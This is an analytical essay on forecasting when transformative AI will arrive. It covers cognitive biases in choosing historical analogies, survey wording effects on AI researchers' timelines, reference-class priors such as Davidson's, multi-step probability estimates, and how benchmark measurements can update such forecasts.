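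Gwern Branwen's essay *Technology Forecasting* gives a reason to think that technologies succeed more often than sceptics expect. Critics tend to find one step that looks impossible and dismiss the whole project, although engineers can usually replace the step or go around it. A technology fails only if every approach to it fails, which is why the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme pursued several methods at once. Thomas Edison tried hundreds of filaments before he had a useful light bulb.

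The logic is sound, but the examples are all successes, and in most of them someone with a lot of money or patience kept going until a method worked. Fusion researchers have also tried many routes, including several shapes of magnetic container and giant lasers. Having many routes helps less if they can all fail for the same reason. Suppose there are ten routes, each with a 20 percent chance of working. If they are independent, the chance that at least one works is 89 percent. Now suppose there is a 50 percent chance of a shared obstacle that blocks all ten, and that each route has a 40 percent chance of working if there is none. Each route still has a 20 percent chance overall, but the chance that at least one works is only about 50 percent. The essay allows for this by advising forecasters to check whether any step is a bottleneck that nobody can get around. For AI, people have long disputed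 whether present designs lack some essential capacity, and counting famous inventions does not help settle that.

Survivorship also distorts the argument that technologies spread slowly. Steam and electricity are famous because they eventually transformed the economy, and the long wait is part of what makes their histories interesting. Television is rarely described as a great transition, though it went from 9 percent of American homes in 1950 to 87 percent in 1960. It may be a poor guide to AI in business because it needed no new factory layouts, but a list of slow cases that leaves out the quick ones still can't show how often diffusion is slow.

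### Experiments on memory and resemblance

Psychologists have tested how people judge from the examples that come to mind, mostly using questions with known answers. *Availability* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1973), which reports the best-known series of these tests, proposed that people estimate how common something is by how easily they can think of instances. This usually works because common things are easier to recall, but it fails when something other than frequency makes an instance memorable.

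Tversky and Kahneman tested whether fame affects how people judge frequency. Listeners heard a recording of 39 names, one every two seconds. Some lists had 19 famous women, such as Elizabeth Taylor, and 20 less famous men, and in others the sexes were reversed. People asked to write down the names recalled an average of 12.3 of the 19 famous ones and 8.4 of the 20 others. A separate group of 99 people had to say whether the list contained more men or more women, and 80 of them wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. The real difference was only one name, so a slight bias in memory was enough to produce the wrong answer. The experiment therefore does not show that fame makes people misjudge frequencies by a large factor. When they asked listeners to judge how often pairs of words had occurred together, the judgements were generally accurate, with a small, steady bias.

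Errors can be much larger outside the laboratory. Yudkowsky's own essay on this bias, *Availability*, describes a 1978 study in which people thought that accidents killed about as many people as disease and that murder was more common than suicide. Disease actually killed about sixteen times as many people as accidents, and suicide twice as many as murder, but accidents and murders get more attention.

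Tversky and Kahneman also described, but did not test, a mistake that closely fits the AI debate. A clinician judging whether a depressed patient will attempt suicide thinks of past suicidal patients, because those are the ones the clinician remembers. Nearly all of them were severely depressed, so the clinician concludes that this patient is in great danger. The right comparison is with all depressed patients, most of whom never attempt suicide. Similarly, a forecaster who recalls inventions that arrived unexpectedly will notice that experts had dismissed nearly all of them, and may conclude that a dismissed technology is likely to arrive. The forecaster should instead ask how many of all the technologies that experts dismissed eventually arrived.

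Even an irrelevant resemblance to a past case can mislead. Gilovich (1981), *Seeing the past in the present*, asked 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches to rate imaginary young players. They gave higher ratings when the description included an irrelevant comparison with a current professional in the same position. In another experiment, 42 political science students recommended a response to an invented international crisis. Some read a description with incidental reminders of the Second World War, such as refugees fleeing in boxcars and a briefing in Winston Churchill Hall. Others read one with reminders of Vietnam, such as refugees in small boats and a hall named after Dean Rusk, the American secretary of state during that war. Students who read the Second World War version favoured stronger intervention, although the strategic situation was the same in both.

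The groups were small and the cases were invented, but the sportswriters and coaches were making the kind of judgment they made for a living, so expertise did not protect them. AI and the atomic bomb share features that are easy to picture, such as brilliant scientists, secrecy, and rivalry between great powers. Most of these similarities are relevant to how dangerous AI might be or how governments will treat it, but not obviously to how many years of research remain.

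### One recalled case or many

People do better when they collect more cases, at least in the settings researchers have tried. In *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012) found that private-equity investors made better decisions when they used a reference class of past deals than when they used a few deals they already knew well. In a second study, a method that used a wide class of films but gave extra weight to the most similar ones forecast film revenues better than standard statistical models.

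McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters* describes a similar exercise. A group at a private-equity firm forecast the return on an investment by working through its plan step by step, and the median forecast was about 50 percent. They then filled in a table of similar investments and found that their forecast was more than double the return on the most similar ones. Some deals do earn twice the usual return, so the forecast could still have been right, but the group now had to explain why theirs would. The article also quotes a film studio head who said he typically used one earlier film to forecast a new film's revenue, and had never used more than two.

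Business decisions like these have many comparable cases. Conflicts between people or countries are more varied, which makes them a little more like the AI question. *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2004), a working paper published in a journal in 2007, tested whether experts use analogies better when they have to do it systematically. Green and Armstrong suspected that people normally find one case that supports their view and stop. American officials, for example, had approved an oil refinery in Maine by comparing the site with Milford Haven in Wales, which had not been operating long enough to show whether it was safe. A supertanker ran aground at Milford Haven in 1996 and spilled 70,000 tonnes of oil.

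Green and Armstrong wrote disguised descriptions of eight real disputes, including a nurses' pay claim, a hostile takeover and a quarrel between two countries over a dam, and listed three to six possible outcomes for each. Some experts chose the outcome they expected. Others listed as many similar disputes as they could, rated the similarity of each from 0 to 10, and said which of the possible outcomes each one matched. The researchers then used the outcome of the most similar dispute as the forecast, regardless of what the expert expected.

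| How the forecast came about | Correct |
|---|---|
| Choosing an outcome at random | 28% |
| Expert's unaided judgement | 32% |
| Structured analogies, expert recalled one case | 38% |
| Structured analogies, all experts | 46% |
| Structured analogies, expert recalled two or more cases | 56% |
| As above, with direct experience of the closest case | 60% |

An expert who remembered a single case did only slightly better than one who remembered none. In the 22 forecasts where experts contradicted their own analogies, they were right 25 percent of the time, while the mechanical rule applied to the same analogies was right 45 percent of the time. Discussing the problem with colleagues took longer and did not help, and neither did more years of experience in conflict management.

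The comparison between one case and several is weaker than the table suggests, because the researchers did not assign people to recall one or two, and experts who can think of several similar disputes may know more. There were only eight disputes, and on the nurses' claim unaided judgement did better than analogies. Using more cases did not always help. When the researchers pooled all 210 analogies in various ways, accuracy fell to about 40 percent, lower than when they used each expert's closest case. Together with the film study, this suggests that similarity matters as well as number, and that a long list of loosely related inventions might do worse than a short list of close ones.

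Forecasters of transformative AI can't easily meet the conditions under which the method worked best. Nobody alive has direct experience of the industrial revolution, and the forecasters are predicting a date that might fall anywhere over a century or more, instead of choosing among three to six outcomes. They can still list several cases, and write down what each would imply, before reaching a conclusion.

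### What moves the answers of AI researchers

None of these experiments concerned AI. The closest direct evidence about AI timelines comes from surveys that asked the same question in different words. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. One question was about high-level machine intelligence, defined as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

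They asked every question about dates in two ways, each to a random half of the respondents. One half gave the probability that the milestone would arrive within a fixed number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. The other half gave the number of years until the probability would reach 10, 50 and 90 percent. Both sets of answers give three points on a curve of probability over time, yet the first group's curve reached a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence after 34 years, in 2057, and the second group's after 17 years, in 2040.

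Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, also found this difference in a 2019 survey of AI researchers. Asking for years instead of probabilities made timelines 57 percent shorter. One possible reason is that people asked about the next 50 years spread their probability over all 50, but the surveys do not test this. Grace and colleagues do not know which version is more accurate, and their headline date of 2047 gives the two equal weight.

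That headline date had moved 13 years closer since the 2022 survey, after a year that included the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Changing the form of the question moved the answer more, by 17 years. The news still had an effect, because even the later of the two 2023 answers, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 figure of 37 years.

Examples may also be directly involved in another contrast in the survey, the 69-year gap between the forecast dates for machines that outperform humans at every task and for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues attribute this gap to deployment. But the 2023 questions on tasks and on occupations both told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption", so deployment should not explain it, though some respondents may have ignored the instruction. The gap was also more than sixty years in 2016 and 2022. For the 2016 round, *When Will AI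 Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported a 50% chance of full automation within 122 years.

The people who answered about occupations first worked through four examples: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. They then named a job that would be among the last for machines to take over, and after that estimated when machines would be able to do all jobs. Grace and colleagues suggest that thinking through specific examples may have changed their overall expectations. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date than someone thinking about tasks in general. The jobs people named are consistent with their choosing familiar examples. The most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77. But AI researchers may also have good reasons to think that research is hard to automate.

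The survey can't separate this explanation from the others. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some respondents may also have thought that occupations include physical work and tasks do not. A later survey could test the effect of the four example jobs by leaving them out for a random half of respondents.

One memorable milestone can't settle which wording is better. The respondents' combined forecast gave even odds that AI would be able to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years, or by about 2050. Live Science (September 2026), in *"Why would you ruin your career?"*, reported that OpenAI's agents had solved one of those problems, Navier–Stokes, less than three years after the survey. That is a very large miss, and it favours the earlier dates.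 But it is one milestone out of 39, and it comes to mind because it was in the news. If each of the 39 had a 5 percent chance of arriving so far ahead of its forecast, we would expect about two to do so. Testing whether AI researchers' forecasts tend to be too late requires scoring all 39.

The Forecasting Research Institute asks a panel of AI specialists to rate how large AI's impact will be by 2040 on a scale of past technologies. The scale runs from a "technology of the year", such as a virtual-reality headset, to a "technology of the millennium", such as the printing press. The median answer was a technology of the century, with electricity and the car as examples. The scale gives people a shared vocabulary, and "as big as electricity" is easier to picture than a percentage of economic growth. But two specialists who expect the same future could give different answers if they disagree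 about how much electricity did for the economy, as economic historians do. The labels may also suggest a pace, since someone who remembers that electric motors took forty years to produce large economic gains may find it hard to imagine a technology on that scale arriving by 2040.

None of these surveys showed different past technologies to different respondents and then compared their AI timelines. The wording results show that AI researchers' timelines can shift by a factor of two for reasons unrelated to AI, so a vivid story could plausibly shift them too. The results do not show how far, or whether a story about the atomic bomb would have any effect on people who work with AI every day and have more relevant evidence to consider.

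The experiment would be easy to run. One random group of researchers would read a page about the chain reaction and the Wright brothers, another would read a page about steam and the electric motor, and a third would read neither. All three groups would then estimate when the capability will first exist and, separately, when its effect on the economy will match that of the industrial revolution. The questions are separate because the chain reaction and Wright brothers stories are mainly about a technology's arrival, while the steam and electric motor stories are mainly about its diffusion. The sample would not have to be very large, since Zhang and colleagues detected the effect of question wording with fewer than 300 people.

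## AI timelines built on a stated class of past technologies

One way to avoid picking convenient examples is to name the class of past cases before calculating what it implies. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, did this for AI in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021). He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College founded AI as a research field. Once a year this person learned how many people were working on AI, how much computing power they used, and whether they had built AGI. Davidson asked what probability the person should have given in 2021 to AGI arriving by the end of 2036. He defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human for no more money, so his forecast covers when the capability will exist, not its spread through the economy.

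### Turning past projects into a yearly chance

Davidson assumed that each year of research has the same unknown chance of producing AGI. The forecaster starts with a first-trial probability, *f*, which is a guess at the chance of success in the first year. Each failed year lowers the estimate, and after *n* failed years the estimated chance for the next year is 1/(1/*f* + *n*).

The guess can be thought of as an imaginary track record, with an *f* of 1/300 equivalent to one success in 300 tries. Each real year of failure adds a try but no success, so after 64 failures the record is one success in 364 tries.

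By the end of 2020, AI researchers had spent 64 years trying and failing to build AGI. If *f*, the chance of success in the first year, is 1/300, the chance of failing again is 363/364 in 2021, 364/365 in 2022, and so on up to 378/379 in 2036. The product of these sixteen fractions simplifies to 363/379, or 95.8 percent, which leaves a 4.2 percent chance of AGI by 2036. That chance is 8.9 percent if *f* is 1/100 and 1.5 percent if it is 1/1000.

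Davidson used four reference classes to choose *f*:

| Class of past cases | Evidence | First-trial probability | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a research field set out to build | Eleven successes, with a median of 75 years | 1/3000 to 1/50, cautiously 1/300 | 0.5% to 12%, cautiously 4.2% |
| Transformative technologies under development in 2020 | Ten attempts, with fewer than 0.5 successes expected in ten years | Below 1/100 | Below 8.9% |
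| Technologies that transformed work and society | Two in all of history | Below 1/130 | Below 7.7% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | An open one has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in the next year | 1/170 | 6.4% |

He gave most weight to the ambitious technologies, because AI is also a serious field whose researchers are trying to build something that experts think is possible. But all eleven of his examples succeeded, so the class has survivorship bias. He tried to correct for this by assuming only a 25 percent chance of success within a hundred years, which corresponds to an *f* of 1/300.

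The technologies under development in 2020 provide a check on *f*, because if it were high for every ambitious project, a forecaster would have to predict a revolution every few years. Expecting fewer than 0.5 successes from ten projects over ten years implies a yearly chance below 1/200 for each, and a project that started at 1/100 falls to 1/200 after a century of failure. The mathematical conjectures have the best data, but he trusted them least because proving a theorem may have little in common with building AGI. He called all four arguments fairly weak, combined them by judgement, and settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with a central value of 1/300.

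Even rough reference classes are good enough to reject Laplace's rule, which a forecaster could use to avoid relying on past technologies. Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed the rule for someone who knows nothing about an event except how often it has happened, and it amounts to setting *f* at 1/2. For AI, it gives a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2036. It also implies that researchers had a 50 percent chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91 percent chance within ten, which is absurd to anyone who knows how long ambitious research takes.

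Under this rule, 64 years of failed research lower the yearly chance of AGI by less than a fifth, from 1/300 to 1/364. This drop is too small to support the argument, which people sometimes make, that AGI can't be near because researchers have been failing for so long. Someone who gets a very low probability of AGI by 2036 must have started by assuming that it would take many centuries.

The history of flight does not settle when serious work on a technology begins, but for AI the start date makes surprisingly little difference. With *f* at 1/300, the chance by 2036 is 4.8 percent if the count starts in 2000, when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable, and 4.1 percent if it starts in 1945, with the first digital computer. The count could even start in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have been trying to automate their work since then. If each year is weighted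 by how much technological progress it saw, that start gives about 3 percent.

### Counting effort instead of years

The calculation so far treats 1960, when very few people worked on AI, as equal to 2020. Davidson therefore tried counting each 1 percent rise in the total researcher-years spent on AI as one attempt. He took 4.3 percent a year, the average growth of the American research workforce from 1930 to 2014, as normal for a research field. The number of AI papers had been growing by about 11 percent a year, and a field growing that fast has about two and a half times as many 1 percent rises each year as a normal field would.

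On this count, the 64 years up to 2020 equal about 159 ordinary years, and the 16 years to 2036 equal about 40. With *f* at 1/300, the chance by 2036 is about 40/498, or 8 percent, nearly double the earlier figure. The extra past failures lower the estimate only a little, because they are added to 300 imaginary tries, while the extra future tries raise it almost in proportion.

Computing power has grown much faster than the number of researchers. Its price fell about a hundred-billion-fold between 1956 and 2020. When Davidson counted each 1 percent rise in the computing power used to train the largest AI system, his central estimate rose to 15 percent, partly because this method makes a later start date more reasonable. The estimate also depended on future spending. His conservative assumption was that the largest training run up to 2036 would cost $100 million, and his aggressive assumption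 was $100 billion. Within two years, the conservative figure had been exceeded. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million.

Davidson averaged the three ways of counting, with a 10 percent initial weight on AGI being impossible, and estimated an 8 percent chance of AGI by 2036 and a 20 percent chance by 2100. Inputs he considered extreme but reasonable gave 2036 estimates from 1 to 18 percent. He also calculated that if AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025, which it had not, the 2036 estimate would fall to 4.6 percent.

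### What the count of years leaves out

The answer varies about sixfold across Davidson's preferred range for *f*. Naming the class in advance does not remove this uncertainty, because people can interpret the same class differently. Estimates based on the ambitious technologies alone could be anywhere from 0.5 to 12 percent.

He suggested testing the method on technologies that people in 1920 expected to matter, but did not run the test. Powered flight allows a quick check. In 1901, ten years after Lilienthal's first gliders, an *f* of 1/300 would have put the chance of powered flight within two years at 0.6 percent, or 0.5 percent counting from Cayley's design of 1799. One such miss proves little, since events with a 0.6 percent chance sometimes happen. But the figure would have been practically the same at the end of 1902, when the Wrights had a glider about twice as efficient as any before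 it. The method counts failed years and leaves out important evidence like that glider's performance.

Fusion power raises the same problem. Physicists were working on it seriously by 1955. A forecaster who puts fusion in the same class as AGI, and counts the years without success from 1955 for fusion and 1956 for AGI, gets a 1 in 371 chance of fusion in 2027 and a 1 in 370 chance of AGI. Progress so far in either field does not affect the comparison.

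Each further year without AGI slightly lowers the estimated yearly chance, whatever AI systems can do by then. Six more years without it, from 2021 to 2026, reduce that chance from 1/364 to 1/370. The chance of AGI by 2036 drops more, from 4.2 to 2.6 percent, but mainly because ten years remain instead of sixteen. The more serious fault is that no achievement short of AGI can raise the yearly chance. Davidson deliberately excluded such achievements and offered his result as a starting point, to be adjusted for what people know about AI itself.

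The rule also makes 1957 the most likely single year for AGI, which is plainly wrong if AGI needs several separate breakthroughs. He tried a version that requires several breakthroughs, keeping the chance of success in the first hundred years the same. This moved probability from the early years to later ones and raised the probability of AGI by 2036 from 4.2 percent to between 5.4 and 6.9 percent.

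### Ten steps multiplied together

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, reached a much lower figure by taking the inside view. Ari Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was an engineer at OpenAI. They wrote the essay for an Open Philanthropy contest whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at between about 10 and 45 percent. They listed ten things that must happen for AI to do most human work for less than $25 an hour by 2043, then estimated the chance of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

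| What must happen by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers find the algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns new work faster than people do | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% |
| Engineers build cheap, capable robots | 60% |
| Companies greatly expand chip and power production | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% |
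| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| A severe depression does not derail progress | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

The step for running costs lowers the total most. Without it, the other nine steps would give 2.5 percent. The risk of the five derailments alone brings the chance down to 38 percent, so on these numbers even someone certain that the technical steps will succeed should think transformative AGI by 2043 less likely than not.

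Allyn-Feuer and Sanders know that multiplying almost any ten probabilities gives a small number, since even ten steps at 80 percent each come to 11 percent. They argue that their steps are general enough to cover every realistic route, and that they estimated each step's probability assuming the earlier ones had succeeded. For instance, they assume that if AGI is on its way, companies will build chip factories and power stations far faster than they do today.

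That second safeguard is hard to apply fully. AI that can do most mental work and learn faster than people could add a vast amount of engineering labour to the development of robots and chips. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders doubt that AI would speed up chip design much, because the energy efficiency of chips is approaching physical limits. A reader who disagrees and assigns 90 percent to each of the first five steps, leaving the derailment estimates unchanged, gets 22 percent, well inside the judges' range.

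This estimate uses past cases in only a few places. For example, its 95 percent chance that no depression delays AGI assumes that a severe depression happens every 200 years and has an even chance of causing a delay. Davidson's yearly rule with *f* at 1/300 gives about 6 percent by 2043, roughly fifteen times as high as this estimate. Much of the gap may come from the different targets, because Davidson asked when AGI will exist, while Allyn-Feuer and Sanders required it to be in use across the economy, including in robots.

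### Are the past cases similar enough?

A more basic objection is that no past case resembles AGI closely enough to supply a base rate. Yudkowsky (2021) raised it in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* against a different Open Philanthropy report, written by Ajeya Cotra in 2020. Cotra used biological quantities, ranging from the activity of one human brain to that of every animal brain in evolutionary history, to estimate how much computing power it would take to train transformative AI. She then estimated when somebody could afford that much. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* gives her results as a 10 percent chance by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100.

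Yudkowsky wrote his reply as an imaginary dialogue in which one character insists that the brain's computing power is a base rate, so a humble forecaster must centre any estimate on it. Yudkowsky answers that a base rate has to come from things that are "sufficiently similar", and that engineers will use computing power in a completely different way from evolution. The brain runs on about 20 watts, and nobody concludes that AGI will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts. In his view the date depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at a given level of knowledge, and only the first can be read off a graph.

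This objection applies less to Davidson than to Cotra, because he mostly compared research projects with other research projects, though he used brain and evolution figures in one version of his count of computing power. But he conceded that each of his classes had unclear relevance, poor data, or both. Someone who thinks AGI has nothing in common with the steam engine or an unproved theorem will not be persuaded by an average of several such classes.

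Yudkowsky uses a base rate of his own, however. His main reason for distrusting all AI timelines is that people almost never get the date of a new technology right more than about two years ahead. He cites flight and nuclear weapons, which people foresaw without predicting that they would arrive in 1903 and 1945. Both examples are subject to the usual selection effect, because they are picked for being memorable. They support a general suspicion of precise dates, but they can't show that wide ranges such as Cotra's are worthless.

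In the comments on the essay, the researcher Carl Shulman defended forecasting from inputs. Computing power for AI had grown by many orders of magnitude and research labour by only a few, so he thought forecasters should model computing power most carefully. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, added results from chess. Modern software could have won the 1995 computer chess championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's computing budget, and modern hardware could have cut that budget more than a thousandfold. On that comparison, hardware mattered far more. But if the goal is to match 2015 play, software matters more, because the old programs barely improve with more computing power. This partly supports Yudkowsky, since a forecaster in 1995 could have predicted hardware progress accurately and still not known how much hardware a better program would need.

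### Seventy years of forecasts about AI

Forecasts about AI itself might seem the most relevant class of all. Some of the best-known are these:

| Made in | Forecaster | Forecast | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, AI pioneers | A computer will be world chess champion within ten years | Happened after 39 years |
| 1965 | Herbert Simon | Machines will do any work a person can within twenty years | Did not happen |
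| 1988 | Hans Moravec, roboticist | Machines will surpass people in every important way within fifty years | Not yet due |
| 1993 | Vernor Vinge, mathematician and novelist | Superhuman intelligence, probably between 2005 and 2030 | Not yet due |
| 1999 | Eliezer Yudkowsky | An AI will improve itself far beyond human level around 2020 | Did not happen |

The list is short, and people remember most of its entries because they were bold, so it can't be used to estimate a failure rate. The record is also easily distorted. In the dialogue, Yudkowsky has Moravec predict human-level AI for about 2010, but several readers, including Christiano and Daniel Kokotajlo, went back to Moravec's writing and disagreed. They found that he had expected a $10 million supercomputer to match the brain's computing power before 2010 and a $1,000 computer to do so by 2030. He expected intelligent machines to arrive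 over the following decades, so the deadline for this standard example of a failed AI forecast has not yet passed.

*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* also cites a rule, attributed to Charles Platt, that forecasters always put human-level AI thirty years away. Cotra's median, published in 2020, was almost exactly thirty years away. Sarma and colleagues report a similar pattern in a limited set of old predictions, where forecasters put AGI roughly 15 to 25 years ahead regardless of when they were asked. If forecasters always gave the same interval, their dates would carry no information about when AGI will arrive.

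Recent forecasts have broken the pattern. On Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, the median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. In about six years, the forecast went from fifty years away to seven. Sarma and colleagues caution that the website must define AGI by criteria it can check, which sets a lower bar than many other definitions.

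It is too early to score Cotra's date, but the assumptions behind it can be checked. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), she correctly foresaw the rise in spending and the importance of computing power, but underestimated how quickly researchers would learn to use it more efficiently. She assumed that efficiency would improve by about 30 percent a year, but it improved by about 200 percent. Because of this and smaller errors, her figures implied that effective computing power would grow 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew 10.7-fold. Growth of twelve orders of magnitude takes about 22 years at the slower rate and about 12 at the faster one.

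Cotra based the 30 percent figure mainly on one study of image recognition, lowered it to be cautious, and said that she had spent the least time on this part of the model. A later model by Davidson, which allowed for AI speeding up AI research, had a median of 2043. When the blogger John Crox put measured growth rates into it in 2025, it gave about 2030. One wrong input can therefore move a detailed model's forecast by more than a decade, and none of these authors could have found the right value by studying past inventions.

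The same events support Yudkowsky only in part. He was right that Cotra's dates looked too late, but he expected new methods to overturn her calculation, and Astral Codex Ten finds that progress has mostly been smooth and measurable. He also suspected that the design behind the GPT models, scaled up with the training methods of 2021, would stall not far beyond GPT-3. The models of 2026 have gone far past GPT-3, though they are not an exact test of that claim because companies have since added new training methods.

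AI experts can disagree widely even about near-term milestones. In a 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, a quarter of experts gave a probability of 81 percent or more to AI solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and another quarter gave 30 percent or less. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem came fourteen years before that deadline.

### What direct measurement adds in late 2026

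The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as the professionals whom clients paid to do them. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), where the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2. Over the same period, the yearly chance of AGI under Davidson's rule, with *f* at 1/300, fell from 1 in 369 to 1 in 370.

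Two results are too few to show which curve the scores will follow. A straight line through them reaches 100 percent around the middle of 2028. Test scores often follow an S-curve, and if the odds of success keep multiplying at the same rate, AI passes 95 percent by the end of 2027. The remaining projects are probably the hardest, and even a perfect score wouldn't cover physical work or jobs that someone learns over months inside an organisation.

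A longer series from METR, a research organisation, tracks the length of tasks that AI agents can complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take human professionals. According to Sarma and colleagues, that length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. They expected agents to handle week-long projects by the late 2020s if that rate held, and as early as the end of 2026 if a recent acceleration continued. Agents now often finish day-long software tasks, and reaching five-day ones would take a little over two more doublings, or about 16 months at the older rate.

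### Weighing measurements against a reference class

Davidson says his method stops being useful when people can measure what fraction of the way to a goal they have come and how fast they are moving. They should then extrapolate from those measurements, as forecasters do with the number of transistors on a chip. Similarly, if Apple has announced when the next iPhone goes on sale, nobody needs a list of past products to guess the date.

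AI in 2026 only partly meets these conditions. Researchers can measure how fast AI systems are improving, but they don't agree on which score would amount to AGI. Sarma and colleagues add that extrapolating a trend can't predict a plateau or a breakthrough, and that scores lose meaning when developers train for the test or the questions leak into the training data.

A forecaster can combine the two kinds of evidence with a likelihood ratio, which here compares a world where AGI arrives by 2036 with one where it does not. The table starts with the chances of AGI by the end of 2036 that the yearly rule gives at the end of 2026, then applies two invented ratios.

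| First-trial probability | Before the measurements | If they are 10 times as likely with AGI by 2036 | If they are 100 times as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 5.6% | 37% | 86% |
| 1/300 | 2.6% | 21% | 73% |
| 1/1000 | 0.9% | 9% | 48% |

Without measurements, the choice of *f* changes the answer by a factor of six. If the measurements have a likelihood ratio of 10, the choice changes the answer by a factor of about four, and if the ratio is 100, by less than two. The reference class matters less when the measurements better distinguish a world where AGI is near from one where it is far.

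Choosing the likelihood ratio requires knowledge of AI. Deep Blue could only play chess, so its win was almost no evidence about AGI, and a ratio near 1 was right. The Remote Labor Index covers many kinds of paid work, so its ratio should be much higher. But a forecaster who thinks present designs lack some essential ability may still choose 3 where an engineer at an AI company chooses 100.

Most current forecasters combine the evidence less formally. Models based on computing power use a measured speed of progress and estimate the distance still to go by comparison, usually with the brain. The AI Futures Project uses task length instead. Its researchers guessed that AI would begin to seriously speed up its own development once it could handle tasks lasting between a few weeks and a few months. The dispute over whether scaling up present designs will be enough is mainly about the distance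 still to go.

Discussion does not reliably settle such disputes. In a tournament on existential risks, experts and generalist forecasters with strong records on short-term questions exchanged arguments for months and still disagreed substantially about AI. A more promising exercise is for each side to write down, before the next Remote Labor Index result, what score it would expect if AGI were five years away and what score it would expect if AGI were forty years away. If a side expects the same score in both cases, the result should not change its AI timeline.
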